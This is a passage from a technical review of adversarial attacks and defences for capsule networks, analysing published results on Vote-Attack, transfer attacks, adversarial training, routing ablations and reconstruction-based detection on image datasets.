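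Capsule networks are meant to handle rotated and shifted objects well. To test this under attack, Gu and colleagues trained a capsule network and ResNet18 on ordinary CIFAR10 images, then shifted the test images by up to two pixels, rotated them by up to a given angle and attacked them with PGD. ResNet18's accuracy under attack was zero at every angle. The capsule network's accuracy, in percent, was as follows:

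| Transformation | No attack | Caps-Attack | Vote-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8 | 17.3 | 4.83 |
| Shift, up to 15° | 86.09 | 5.82 | 1.15 |
| Shift, up to 30° | 69.44 | 2.89 | 0.54 |
| Shift, up to 60° | 49.37 | 1.63 | 0.32 |
| Shift, up to 90° | 42.62 | 1.11 | 0.23 |

Under the mildest transformation, the network's clean accuracy fell by 7 points, but its robust accuracy under Caps-Attack fell by two thirds. Saturation could explain part of this, because a network that classifies a tilted image with less confidence has a shorter output for the true class, which gives the attack a more useful gradient. But accuracy under Vote-Attack, which mostly avoids saturation, fell by an even larger factor. A more likely explanation is that the tilted images lie closer to a class boundary than the upright ones.

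In a similar test, Gu and colleagues trained the original 2017 architecture on MNIST and tested it on AffNIST, a set of rotated, shifted, scaled or sheared digits. The capsule network was more accurate than a convolutional baseline on clean AffNIST images (79.12% against 66.08%). Under FGSM with a limit of 0.3, its accuracy fell to 15.61% when the attack targeted the output capsules and to 10.43% when it targeted the votes, almost the same as the baseline's 10.18%.

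### Perturbations borrowed from other networks

Gu and colleagues also ran transfer attacks on CIFAR10, using PGD and three kinds of network, including VGG19, a 19-layer convolutional network. The table gives the transfer success rate in percent.

| Perturbations made on | Tested on VGG19 | Tested on ResNet18 | Tested on capsule network |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 83.79 | 71.81 | 80.38 |
| ResNet18 | 93.94 | 97.26 | 97.53 |
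| Capsule network, Caps-Attack | 35.64 | 37.59 | 46.43 |
| Capsule network, Vote-Attack | 41.49 | 43.45 | 55.34 |

If the 97.53% in the second row is the share of images that the capsule network misclassified, the network kept about 2.5% accuracy. That is lower than its accuracy under PGD with its own gradients, whether they are computed through the output capsules (17.3%) or through the votes (4.83%). This is a classic sign of gradient masking, and it suggests that Vote-Attack also misses some adversarial examples.

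Gu and colleagues never define the rate, but counting only images that the capsule network had classified correctly before the attack would put its accuracy at about 2.3%, so the choice of images hardly matters. A different perturbation limit would matter more, and they give no limit for this test. A network's row and column also cannot refer to the same trained copy. PGD fooled ResNet18 on every image in the white-box test, yet the table gives 97.26% for ResNet18 against itself. The capsule network's figure against itself is 46.43%, although a white-box Caps-Attack succeeds on over 80% of images. Presumably Gu and colleagues trained a second copy of each network and attacked that.

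The paper attributes the high success rate of perturbations made on ResNet18 to the backbone, which the capsule network shares. The shared backbone explains why these perturbations reach the capsules so reliably, but not why the white-box attack, which had access to the same backbone, did worse.

Perturbations made for VGG19, which has a different architecture, fooled the capsule network 80.38% of the time and ResNet18 71.81% of the time. Putting capsules on top of ResNet18 therefore gave no protection against perturbations made for another network, and may have made it slightly more vulnerable to them. This agrees with what Hinton and colleagues had found for matrix capsules.

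Perturbations made on the capsule network transferred poorly in the other direction. They were also smaller, with an average L2 norm under PGD of about 1.1, compared with 1.48 for those made on ResNet18, even though both attacks had the same limit per pixel. Smaller perturbations generally transfer less well, so the low rates do not necessarily mean that capsule networks have weaknesses of their own.

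### Networks trained on adversarial images

Adversarial training generates attacked images during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. The PGD-based version from Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR10 at a perturbation limit of 0.031. It was one of two defences, out of the nine that Athalye and colleagues examined, that did not rely on obfuscated gradients. This makes it a useful test for capsules, because gradient masking should have less effect on a comparison between adversarially trained networks.

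Gu and colleagues trained both kinds of network on 8-step PGD images and tested them with 40-step PGD. They generated the capsule network's training images using either Caps-Attack alone or a loss that combined Caps-Attack and Vote-Attack. All figures are accuracies in percent.

| Dataset | Network and training | No attack | PGD on the output | PGD on the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | ResNet18 | 79.45 | 43.91 | – |
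| CIFAR10 | Capsule, Caps-Attack | 75.0 | 45.49 | 43.65 |
| CIFAR10 | Capsule, both attacks | 76.42 | 49.62 | 44.12 |
| SVHN | ResNet18 | 87.9 | 36.05 | – |
| SVHN | Capsule, Caps-Attack | 86.0 | 33.40 | 30.44 |
| SVHN | Capsule, both attacks | 83.89 | 39.13 | 34.92 |

The capsule network's advantage disappears. After training on Caps-Attack, its accuracy under Vote-Attack on CIFAR10 was 43.65%, compared with 43.91% for ResNet18, a difference well within the variation between runs. On SVHN, the capsule network was clearly less accurate, at 30.44% compared with 36.05%. Its clean accuracy was also lower on both datasets.

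Training on Caps-Attack also nearly closes the gap between the two attacks. On undefended networks, attacking the votes lowered accuracy by 12 points more than attacking the output on CIFAR10 and 27 points more on SVHN. After training, the differences were 2 and 3 points. The routing loop is the same before and after training, so its presence alone cannot obscure gradients. Adversarial training usually makes a network less confident, which would shorten the true class's output and move it out of the flat part of the squashing curve. That fits the saturation explanation, though training may also have changed the votes so that routing has less effect.

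Training on both attacks raises accuracy further, but mostly against the weaker attack. On CIFAR10, it added 4.1 points under Caps-Attack and only 0.5 under Vote-Attack. Testing this network only through its output capsules would overstate its advantage over ResNet18, because it scores 49.62% and leads by almost 6 points in that test but leads by only 0.2 points when the attack targets the votes.

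Gu and colleagues report that training on Vote-Attack alone does not work, but they give no figures. They think the network can adapt its routing to get around the perturbations because Vote-Attack covers only part of the model. Routing has no parameters, so any adaptation has to happen in the votes. For example, the network could learn votes whose plain average is a poor guide to the routed output. Perturbations that push the average towards a wrong class would then do little harm, and the training loss would fall, but an attack through the routing could still succeed. Networks could get around the perturbations in a similar way in the one-step training that Tramèr and colleagues studied.

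### What Gu and colleagues concluded

After Vote-Attack, the undefended capsule networks still had higher robust accuracy than ResNet18, by about 5 points on CIFAR10 and 8 on SVHN under PGD. However, the paper concludes that it is "too early" to call capsule networks more robust. It gives two reasons for caution. The transformation matrices give capsule networks more parameters (about 1.3 million here), and future attacks may lower their accuracy further. The sentence that introduces these reasons, "we did claim CapsNets are more robust for two reasons", is evidently missing "not" after "did", since both reasons count against the claim.

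This caution is justified because the borrowed ResNet18 perturbations already appear to reduce the capsule network's accuracy on CIFAR10 to below 3%, and trying every available attack on each image would reduce it further. Gu and colleagues name certification, which means proving that no perturbation within the limit changes the prediction, as future work.

### Capsules without routing

The stacked capsule autoencoder, which Kosiorek and colleagues introduced in 2019, has no routing loop for an attacker to avoid. A convolutional network finds parts of objects and stores each in a part capsule, which holds six numbers for the part's pose, the probability that the part is present, and other attributes. An attention-based network then combines the parts into object capsules, each of which outputs the probability that its object appears in the image. The model is trained without class labels.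 After training, k-means clustering sorts images into ten groups by their object probabilities, and a matching step assigns each group to a class.

Dai and Xiong (2020), in *An Evasion Attack against Stacked Capsule Autoencoder*, attacked the object capsules directly. Training encourages different object capsules to respond to different classes, so on a clean image the active ones should mostly belong to the true class. The attack selects every object capsule whose presence probability E_i(x) is above the average for that image and calls this set S. It then looks for a perturbation p that minimises

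‖p‖₂ + α Σ_{i∈S} E_i(x + p)

The first term keeps the change small, the second makes the selected objects seem absent, and α sets the balance between them. Like Vote-Attack, the method attacks capsules in the middle of the network rather than the final stage, which here is k-means. It doesn't use the image's label or target a specific wrong class. K-means assigns every image to its nearest group, so once the evidence for the right group is weak enough, it assigns the image to another.

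Dai and Xiong compared three ways of searching for the perturbation. Gradient direction update takes 100 steps along the sign of the gradient, much like BIM. Pixel saliency repeatedly darkens the two pixels whose change most weakens the selected capsules while strengthening the others. The third method uses the Adam optimiser and adjusts α by binary search, as Carlini and Wagner do with their constant. On the two greyscale datasets, a mask confines the changes to the object and its edges, since stray marks on a black background are easy to see.

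Each attack ran on 5,000 images that the network had classified correctly. The table gives the success rate and, in brackets, the average L2 norm of the perturbation.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Gradient direction | Pixel saliency | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.8% | 97.9% (2.63) | 100% (3.80) | 100% (1.08) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 63.2% | 98.4% (3.05) | 99.6% (4.09) | 100% (1.42) |
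| Traffic signs, 10 classes | 60.1% | 100% (2.19) | 97.8% (3.74) | 100% (0.96) |

Only the MNIST row is informative about robustness, because the network misclassifies more than a third of clean images on the other two datasets. The attack had no limit on perturbation size, so the norms are more informative than the success rates. Dai and Xiong did not test a convolutional network for comparison. As a rough guide, DeepFool needed an average perturbation of 1.07 to fool the convolutional MNIST network of Michels and colleagues, almost the same as the optimiser's 1.08 here. Even without routing, an architecture that explicitly models parts and wholes thus seems about as easy to fool as one that doesn't.

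A follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Stacked Capsule Autoencoder with Hybrid Adversarial Training* (Dai and Xiong, 2022), set an L2 limit of 4 on perturbations to MNIST images, well above the average change the optimiser had needed. The attack cut accuracy from over 97% to below 1%. Dai and Xiong then retrained the network in two phases. In the first, its object capsules learn to respond to an attacked image as an undefended teacher network responds to the clean one. In the second, the network learns to reconstruct the clean image from the attacked one. On MNIST, accuracy under attack rose to about 82%, while accuracy on clean images fell by about 2 points. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy under attack rose to only 37%.

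The 82% applies to an attack with the same objective as the one that produced the training images, which was to suppress the active object capsules. Capsule networks trained on both Caps-Attack and Vote-Attack improved mainly against one of the two, so success against one objective is not strong evidence of robustness to others. An obvious next test for the retrained autoencoder would be an attack that raises the activation of a wrong class's object capsules.

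### Later capsule designs

No published attack on capsule networks with dynamic routing seems to improve on Vote-Attack, and later work has mostly returned to standard attacks. For instance, *RobCaps*, a 2023 comparison of capsule architectures, uses PGD and Carlini–Wagner. Researchers still claim that new designs are robust, but nobody has checked these claims by attacking the votes.

*OrthCaps* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a network that prunes similar capsules and replaces dynamic routing with a single pass of attention. On CIFAR10, under 40 steps of PGD with a perturbation limit of 0.1, about three times the limit in the Vote-Attack tests, the network kept 23.52% accuracy, compared with 14.62% for an ordinary capsule network and 0.35% for a seven-layer convolutional network. It would be surprising if networks with no adversarial training resisted such large perturbations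 this well, and gradient masking is a likely alternative explanation. A possible cause is that the network replaces softmax with a function that sets small coefficients to exactly zero, and a vote with zero weight passes no gradient back along its direct path.

Geng and colleagues also count a longer attack time as a sign of robustness (346 seconds for their network against 17 for the convolutional one). Part of that difference only reflects how long it takes to compute a gradient for each network. On the capsule network of Gu and colleagues, the attack that bypassed the routing was both faster and stronger than the attack that went through it.

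*MSPCaps* describes a network that would be easy to attack through its votes. Its routing compares capsules from a fine and a coarse version of the image, and uses the best match in each region to set the weights. The output is a weighted sum of the coarse votes alone. An attacker could average those votes and ignore the weights, as Vote-Attack does. Because the routing uses only the best match, the other fine capsules in the region receive no gradient through the weights, which gives an attacker another reason to ignore the weights.

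In EM routing, each capsule has a separate activation. Gu and colleagues suggested attacking the votes by flipping these activations but did not try it. Their tests therefore include no attack of this kind on matrix capsules, the type for which robustness was originally claimed.

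## Experiments that remove or replace the routing

Vote-Attack bypasses the routing when it generates perturbations, but the network it attacks still uses routing. Testing whether routing makes a network more robust requires training the same network with and without it and attacking both versions, which few researchers have done. Others have removed or replaced the routing and measured only accuracy on unperturbed inputs, but their results help explain what happens under attack.

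### DeepCaps with one routing pass or three

*RobCaps* (Marchisio, De Marco and colleagues, 2023) first compared whole networks and then varied the routing in one of them. It tested the 2017 capsule network, the deeper DeepCaps and two convolutional networks, ResNet20 and a convolutional twin of DeepCaps with the same depth and a similar number of parameters. The twin had ordinary convolutions and batch normalization in place of capsules and squashing, and a fully connected layer in place of the routed one. The datasets were MNIST, German traffic signs and CIFAR10, with the CIFAR10 images enlarged to 64×64 pixels.

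The table gives accuracy under PGD in percent.

| Dataset | Limit | DeepCaps | ResNet20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.05 | 1.20 | 86.78 |
| Traffic signs | 0.02 | 50.35 | 18.99 |
| CIFAR10 | 0.005 | 37.49 | 1.41 |

On traffic signs and CIFAR10, the convolutional twin was less accurate than DeepCaps at every perturbation limit. But DeepCaps also lost more than half of its 91.52% clean accuracy at a limit of only 0.005, which is little more than one of the 256 brightness levels and about a sixth of what the Vote-Attack tests allowed. On MNIST, DeepCaps failed almost completely at a limit that barely affected ResNet20.

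To test the routing, Marchisio and colleagues trained two more versions of DeepCaps. One ran a single routing pass instead of three, so every vote kept the same weight. The other used self-routing in its last layer, which learns to set the weights without using agreement between votes. The next table shows results for all the networks under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which had to make the network predict a chosen wrong class. Each cell gives the average L2 size of the change to the image, followed by the share of images on which the attack succeeded.

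| Network | MNIST | Traffic signs | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 0.94 (100%) | 0.34 (100%) | 0.12 (100%) |
| Convolutional twin | 0.95 (100%) | 0.59 (100%) | 0.23 (100%) |
| 2017 capsule network | 1.59 (98.6%) | 1.31 (100%) | – |
| DeepCaps, three passes | 1.24 (86.8%) | 1.16 (98.8%) | 0.34 (100%) |
| DeepCaps, one pass | 1.62 (74.0%) | 1.27 (84.11%) | 0.46 (100%) |
| DeepCaps, self-routing | 2.28 (48.6%) | 1.02 (54.4%) | 0.52 (99.2%) |

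The paper concludes that dynamic routing contributes little to robustness, but its results for this attack suggest that routing made the network less robust. Without routing, the attack needed a 31% larger change on MNIST, 9% larger on traffic signs and 35% larger on CIFAR10, and it succeeded on fewer images in the first two datasets.

The results under PGD are less clear. Routing gave DeepCaps a slight advantage on MNIST. For CIFAR10, the text states that accuracy fell faster without routing, which would mean that routing helped, but it presents this as the opposite of the MNIST result and concludes that routing does not help. Either the statement about accuracy or the conclusion must be a slip.

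Marchisio and colleagues suggest that routing can do harm because the transformation matrices sometimes learn a false link between a feature and a class. Routing then amplifies votes that agree on the wrong class as well as votes that agree on the right one. The worked example with three primary capsules behaved this way, but Marchisio and colleagues did not measure the votes, so their explanation is untested.

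### How capsules could help without routing

A capsule network can outperform its convolutional twin even if routing does nothing, because the two differ in other ways. DeepCaps also has vector-valued units, squashing, a three-dimensional convolution, the margin loss and a decoder that reconstructs the image during training. On CIFAR10, the one-pass version needed a change twice as large as the convolutional twin did (0.46 against 0.23), so the advantage must come from something other than routing. Marchisio and colleagues attribute it to the hierarchy of features that capsules learn, but they did not vary the other components one at a time.

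The advantage may also come partly from the attacks. The Carlini–Wagner attack has no limit on the size of the change, so a competent search should fool the network on every image. Fooling rates of 74% and 48.6% therefore fall short of 100% because the search failed on the remaining images. Marchisio and colleagues allowed the search only ten iterations at most on MNIST and five on CIFAR10. If the averages cover only successful attacks, they leave out different images for each network, probably the hardest ones to attack. That would explain the odd result for self-routing on traffic signs, where the attack succeeded on only about half of the images but needed a smaller average change than with dynamic routing.

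On MNIST, the search failed on 13% of images with three routing passes and on 26% with one. If the routing loop had been the main obstacle, removing it should have made the search fail less often. The one-pass network still squashes its output, so this result fits the earlier evidence that squashing hinders an attack more than the loop does.

It also means that CIFAR10 gives the fairest comparison between one pass and three, because the attack succeeded on every image in both cases. Routing did not help there, although a more thorough search might have found smaller changes for either version.

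For CIFAR10, the attack also had to raise the target class's score 0.5 above that of the true class. The length of an output capsule is always below 1, while the raw scores of a convolutional network have no upper limit. If the attack used those raw scores, a gap of 0.5 was much harder to reach on the capsule networks. This could explain part of the capsule networks' lead over the convolutional twin, but not the difference between one routing pass and three.

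On MNIST, Carlini–Wagner also needed a larger L2 change to fool DeepCaps than ResNet20 (1.24 against 0.94), but DeepCaps did far worse under PGD. Both results can be correct, because PGD spreads a tiny change over every pixel, whereas Carlini–Wagner can concentrate a large change on a few pixels. It is therefore hard to call either network more robust on this dataset without naming the norm.

Transferred perturbations give slightly better evidence for a real advantage. On traffic signs and CIFAR10, PGD images made on ResNet20 did less damage to DeepCaps than images made on DeepCaps did to ResNet20. In Gu and colleagues' transfer tests, by contrast, perturbations made on ResNet18 fooled the capsule network almost every time, but that network contained a ResNet18.

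A better test would be to train a network with a single capsule layer and no routing loop, then run both Caps-Attack and Vote-Attack on it. On this network the two attacks differ only in the length of the vector they squash. Any gap between their results would measure the effect of squashing alone, and comparing it with the gap on a routed network would show how much the routing loop adds to the gap.

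Adversarial training would also help, since it nearly closed the gap between the two attacks in the earlier experiments. Marchisio and colleagues trained DeepCaps on PGD images with a limit of 0.03, and the average change that the Carlini–Wagner attack needed on CIFAR10 rose from 0.34 to 0.84. They do not report the same training for the one-pass version or the convolutional networks, so the result does not show whether routing made a difference.

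### Learned weights in place of agreement

Self-routing comes from Hahn, Pyeon and Kim (2019), in *Self-Routing Capsule Networks*, who asked whether capsules need agreement at all. Each capsule i has a vector u_i and a separate activation a_i. It also has its own small matrix, which turns u_i into one score per class, and a softmax turns the scores into weights:

c_ij = softmax(W_i^route u_i)_j

The activation of class j is then the average of these weights, in which more active capsules count for more:

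a_j = Σ_i c_ij a_i / Σ_i a_i

Each capsule works independently of the others, and the network computes the weights once. Hahn and colleagues compare the design to a mixture of experts, in which a gate sets how much each of several sub-networks contributes to an answer. They argue that capsules are weak experts, each using its own part of the features, and that averaging them cancels many of their errors.

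The comparison replaced the last two layers of ResNet20 with capsule layers that used dynamic, EM or self-routing. Two convolutional baselines kept the same body, and one had an extra convolutional layer so that having fewer parameters would not put it at a disadvantage. Most of the networks had similar error rates on clean CIFAR10 images (7.94% for ResNet20, 8.17% for self-routing and 8.46% for dynamic routing), but EM routing was worse at 10.25%.

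Hahn and colleagues then attacked images that each network had classified correctly, using targeted and untargeted FGSM with an ε of 0.1. On both CIFAR10 and SVHN, the convolutional baselines were the easiest to fool and the self-routing network was the hardest. Adding capsules to each layer made self-routing even more robust, but often made dynamic and EM routing less robust. Hahn and colleagues take this as a sign that routing by agreement works poorly when many votes are noisy.

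The ranking is strong evidence against the claim that capsule networks resist FGSM because their votes have to agree, since a network with no agreement step resisted it better. But FGSM takes a single large step, which makes it a poor test of robustness. In the early MNIST comparison and on smallNORB, it missed many adversarial images that iterative attacks found. Hahn and colleagues also ran BIM, an iterative attack, and put the results in an appendix.

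Self-routing has no loop, but its formula makes the first gradient a poor guide for an attacker. The class score is an average of softmax outputs, which barely change with the input when a capsule is confident. A capsule that gives the true class 50% of its weight therefore influences the gradient 25 times as much as one that gives it 99%, even when the confident capsules decide the answer. FGSM uses only this first gradient. Attacking the average of the pre-softmax scores would weight the capsules more evenly, much as Vote-Attack bypasses the weights of dynamic routing.

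In NeurIPS's published reviews of *Self-Routing Capsule Networks* (2019), one reviewer suggested that either strong gating matters and agreement does not, or the usual test tasks make no use of agreement. The second interpretation is hard to rule out. Agreement should matter most when a part could belong to several objects, because a self-routing capsule routes its output without using information from the other capsules. The attack studies discussed so far all use pictures of a single object. In the original 2017 experiments, routing helped most on overlapping digits, so an attack on those images would test routing where agreement is more likely to matter.

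Research on mixtures of experts suggests that stable routing weights would give capsule networks only limited protection. *Robust Mixture-of-Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) studied networks in which small routers choose the pathway that each image takes. It defines the routers as robust to an adversarial image if they make the same choices as they did on the clean one. Making the routers more robust prevented some errors but left the network far from robust, because the experts on an unchanged pathway could still give the wrong answer. Later changes to the experts also undid some of the routers' robustness. The parallel is loose because a capsule network weights all its votes instead of selecting a few, but there too, even perfectly stable coupling coefficients cannot help if the votes are wrong.

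### Why networks hardly miss their routing

Routing also does little for clean images, which makes its small effect under attack less surprising. Paik and colleagues trained networks with five routing algorithms on CIFAR10 and compared each with a version in which all weights stayed equal. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Routing algorithm | Equal weights | 3 rounds | 10 rounds |
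|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic | 90.86 | 88.41 | 86.49 |
| EM | 93.03 | 92.56 | 92.35 |
| Wang and Liu's version | 93.39 | 93.16 | 92.32 |
| Group-equivariant | 91.36 | 91.51 | 90.29 |
| Attention-based | 93.20 | 70.27 | 42.57 |

Only the group-equivariant algorithm beat equal weights, and by much less than the variation between runs. Weights drawn at random from between 0.8 and 1.2 did about as well as equal ones. On smallNORB, Paik and colleagues also trained networks with three rounds of routing, then tested them with equal weights. Accuracy rose from 91.11% to 91.39% for dynamic routing and from 91.17% to 91.61% for EM routing.

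That last result helps explain why Vote-Attack works. If a trained network gives nearly the same answers with equal weights, a perturbation that fools the equally weighted votes will usually fool the routed network too.

Extra rounds of dynamic routing mostly push the weights to extremes through the feedback described earlier. EM routing has a similar problem, because a cluster can shrink around a single vote until its measured fit becomes infinite. Paik and colleagues argue that extreme weights make a network overconfident and unable to represent uncertainty about which whole a part belongs to.

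They did not attack their networks, but extreme weights should also make gradients less useful to an attack. A network with ten rounds of routing could therefore look more robust than one with three only because its gradients are less useful. Any study that varies the number of rounds needs an attack that does not depend on the weights.

In another experiment, Paik and colleagues regrouped the capsules' neurons in an arbitrary but fixed way. The network trained just as well. If each capsule had to describe one entity and its properties for routing to work, regrouping the neurons should have made training harder.

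Mitterreiter and colleagues looked for the entities directly. In theory, routing builds a tree for each image, in which strokes belong to loops and loops belong to digits. They tested this by measuring how much each capsule's coefficients vary from image to image in 121 network architectures. The score is 0 if the coefficients never change, and 1 if the capsule sends everything to a single target for each image and uses all its targets equally often across images.

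In networks with five capsule layers, the average scores for the four routing steps were 0.30, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.38. Mitterreiter and colleagues convert these into an effective number of targets per capsule, which was 4.50, 1.72, 1.79 and 3.78, and conclude from the low middle values that the routing there is almost static. But the published figures fit only if each score is multiplied by the number of living capsules in the next layer, which was about 15, 7, 6 and 10 for the four steps. The middle values are therefore low mainly because so many targets have died, not because the surviving routes are more rigid than elsewhere.

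Routing varied most in the last step, which chooses the class and is the only routing step in most of the networks that researchers have attacked. However, the networks in this experiment had at most 16 capsules per layer and ran ten rounds of routing, so their weights could move much further than those of a network with a thousand capsules and three rounds.

Other measurements are stronger evidence against the theory. Every primary capsule was active on every image, but a capsule that represents a particular stroke should be inactive when the stroke is missing. When Mitterreiter and colleagues rotated or shifted an image, the capsules' lengths changed, although in theory only their directions should. Networks with fixed, equal weights were also more accurate than networks with routing.

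Peer and colleagues had found something similar on a smaller scale. They scored how much routing varies between images, and under both dynamic and EM routing the score was the same for images of a single class as for images of all classes. The routing therefore did not seem to depend on what the image showed. Under their own routing rule it did, and they report that this rule makes networks more robust. But they combined the rule with adversarial training, which improves robustness by itself, so their result does not show that the rule alone helps.

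These findings undermine a premise of the original case for capsules. An attacker would have to make many independent parts agree only if the capsules represented parts and the routing checked whether those parts fit together. Neither seems to happen in the networks that researchers have examined.

### Shifted and rotated digits

Gu, Tresp and Hu made the most thorough component-by-component study in *Capsule Network Is Not More Robust Than Convolutional Network*. It tests the three strengths claimed in the 2017 paper: tolerance of affine changes (shifts, rotations, scaling and shearing), recognition of overlapping digits, and compact representations of properties such as stroke width. Despite its title, the study includes no adversarial attacks, because Gu, Tresp and Hu saw little hope of a firm conclusion while attacks and defences kept overtaking each other.

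For the affine test, they trained networks on MNIST digits placed at random on a larger black background, then tested them on AffNIST. They started with a simplified capsule network that has no routing and in which all primary capsules share one transformation matrix per class. They changed one component at a time and averaged each result over five runs.

| Change to the simplified network | AffNIST accuracy (%) |
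|---|---|
| None | 93.55 |
| Dynamic routing added | 90.07 |
| Separate matrix for each capsule | 80.49 |
| Squashing removed | 80.42 |
| Cross-entropy in place of the margin loss | 94.67 |
| Reconstruction removed | 93.49 |

Routing lowered the score by 3.5 points, about twice the combined spread of the runs. The separate matrices of the 2017 design lowered it much more. Gu, Tresp and Hu explain that sharing the matrix and weighting all votes equally amounts to global average pooling, which averages each feature over the whole image, so the feature's position has little effect on the result.

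They then built a plain convolutional network with the same two convolutional layers, average pooling and a single output layer. It reached 94.11% on AffNIST with 5.3 million parameters, while the original capsule network reached 79% with 13.5 million. The convolutional baseline in the 2017 paper had reached only 66%, but it had no average pooling. On overlapping digits, they attribute the capsule network's success mainly to the extra capacity of its matrices. Squashing and conditional reconstruction, which redraws the image from the correct class's capsule alone, did help the network learn compact representations.

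These results bear on adversarial attack only indirectly. A rotation moves the whole picture without being tuned to the network, while an adversarial perturbation leaves everything in place and changes each pixel in the direction that does the most harm. Although average pooling protects against rotations, it offers no obvious protection against adversarial perturbations. ResNet18 uses average pooling and still had 0% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR10.

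Marchisio and colleagues found that DeepCaps handled affine changes much better than the 2017 network but handled PGD worse, so the two kinds of robustness do not always go together, even among capsule networks. Still, the affine results show that routing fails to help with the problem it was meant to solve, which makes it less plausible that it would help with one it was not designed for.

### Claims since 2025

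The belief that capsules resist attack persisted after much of this evidence was published. In the doctoral thesis *Object Learning and Robust 3D Reconstruction*, Sabour (2025) writes that the architecture of capsule networks makes them robust to viewpoint changes and adversarial attacks. The mixed PGD results in *RobCaps* do not support so broad a claim. Sabour also writes that a single routing iteration was enough for state-of-the-art classification, and that further iterations let the network generalize to new viewpoints. The AffNIST results of Gu, Tresp and Hu are evidence against the second claim.

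New designs are still tested weakly. *MSPCaps* (August 2025) could have isolated the effect of its new routing scheme on robustness, because it also trained versions of its network with dynamic routing. On clean CIFAR10 images, the small model reached 88.71% accuracy with the new routing and 87.46% with dynamic routing, while the large model reached 92.88% and 92.56%. But the paper attacked only the versions with the new routing, using FGSM and ten steps of BIM, and compared them with the original capsule network. That network had a clean accuracy of 74.88%, so the large model was 18 points ahead before any attack.

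The small and large models use the same kind of routing, but only the large one stayed accurate as the perturbation grew, so the routing scheme cannot be sufficient for robustness. The large model may not be robust either. The paper does not specify which loss the attack maximized. If it was the margin loss used in training, the gradient would have been zero on images the network classified confidently enough, and accuracy could have stayed high for that reason alone.

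Outside capsule research, the usual standard for testing adversarial robustness is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020. According to *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026), it became the standard after many defences turned out to rely on gradient masking. It runs four attacks with no settings to tune. Three use gradients, and the fourth, Square Attack, needs only the model's outputs. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) notes that this makes masked gradients unlikely to inflate a result.

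AutoAttack sharply reduces the accuracy of networks that have had no special training. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers, found that it brought nearly all of them below 10% accuracy, and partly for that reason used FGSM and PGD for its main results. It would therefore be remarkable if an undefended capsule network stayed accurate under AutoAttack. Nobody seems to have published a test of this, and none of the capsule studies discussed here formally certifies a lower limit on robustness.

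AutoAttack alone would not be enough, because its three gradient attacks would still have to work through the squashing and the routing. Adding Vote-Attack would cover that weakness, and counting an image as robust only if it survived every attack would give the most cautious figure. The perturbation limits could follow *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training*, which tests at 1, 2, 4 and 8 brightness levels out of 255. This range would include the tiny perturbations that *RobCaps* used on CIFAR10 and the larger ones in the Vote-Attack experiments.

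## Detecting attacks by reconstructing the image from the winning capsule

Detecting an attack seems easier than classifying the attacked image correctly, because the network can get the image wrong as long as a separate check flags it before anyone relies on the answer. The 2017 capsule network already has a decoder that can do this check, which it uses during training to reconstruct the image. Frosst and colleagues proposed this use in 2018, and Qin, Frosst and colleagues tested it much more thoroughly in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (2019).

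### The detection rule

The decoder is a small fully connected network. It receives the output capsules of all classes, with every capsule except the winning one set to zero, and draws an image from them. Its input therefore encodes the predicted class as well as the sixteen numbers that describe the object. The detector flags an input x when

‖r(v_p) − x‖₂ > θ

Here v_p is the output capsule of the predicted class, r(v_p) is the image reconstructed from it, and θ is a fixed threshold. Both papers set θ at the 95th percentile of the errors on clean validation images, so about 5% of clean images raise a false alarm. Qin and colleagues did not tune θ, and they note that the best value depends on how likely an attack is. If one image in a thousand were adversarial, 98% of the alarms at this setting would be false, even if the detector caught every attack.

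During training, the decoder receives the capsule of the true class, so it learns to draw only 1s from the capsule for class 1. Suppose an attack on a picture of a 6 corrupts the votes until the capsule for class 1 wins. That capsule is a weighted sum of corrupted votes, so its values either describe an ordinary 1 or are unlike those of any capsule from training. Either way, the drawing should differ from the 6. Frosst and colleagues show examples of both. The decoder drew something close to a 1 from an attacked 6 and an attacked 9. For other attacked digits, no capsule gave a sensible drawing, not even the capsule of the true class.

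The decoder receives only the squashed sum of the votes. Many different sets of votes have the same sum, so the detector cannot check whether the votes agreed. An attacker only has to steer the sum towards a capsule output from which the decoder reconstructs the input well.

A second source of error has nothing to do with the predicted class. If x is the clean image, δ the perturbation and r the drawing, then

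‖r − (x + δ)‖² = ‖r − x‖² + ‖δ‖² − 2 (r − x) · δ

Even if the decoder reconstructed the clean image perfectly, the result would still differ from the perturbed input by ‖δ‖, the size of the perturbation. Qin and colleagues let each MNIST pixel change by up to 0.3, so this error can reach 0.3 × √784 = 8.4. The detector may therefore be responding to noise that the decoder cannot reproduce. Consistent with this, Frosst and colleagues report that it flagged perturbed images whether or not the prediction had changed.

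### Standard attacks

Qin and colleagues compared the capsule network with two convolutional networks that had the same number of parameters and similar accuracy on clean images. The "conditional" network divides its last hidden layer into one group of units per class and passes only the predicted class's group to the decoder. The "unconditional" network passes the whole layer to the decoder.

The table covers untargeted white-box attacks. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of images that the attack caused the network to misclassify. The second is the undetected rate, the percentage of images that were both misclassified and missed by the detector. For FGSM and PGD, the perturbation limit was 0.3 on MNIST and 0.1 on the other datasets.

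| Dataset | Attack | Capsule | Conditional | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGSM | 11 / 0 | 85 / 0 | 64 / 0 |
| MNIST | PGD | 99 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | 100 / 19 | 100 / 28 | 100 / 63 |
| Fashion-MNIST | FGSM | 35 / 29 | 74 / 33 | 62 / 48 |
| Fashion-MNIST | PGD | 87 / 51 | 100 / 24 | 100 / 34 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | 100 / 68 | 100 / 72 | 100 / 87 |
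| SVHN | FGSM | 74 / 67 | 87 / 82 | 88 / 82 |
| SVHN | PGD | 99 / 68 | 100 / 89 | 100 / 92 |
| SVHN | Carlini–Wagner | 100 / 94 | 100 / 90 | 100 / 95 |

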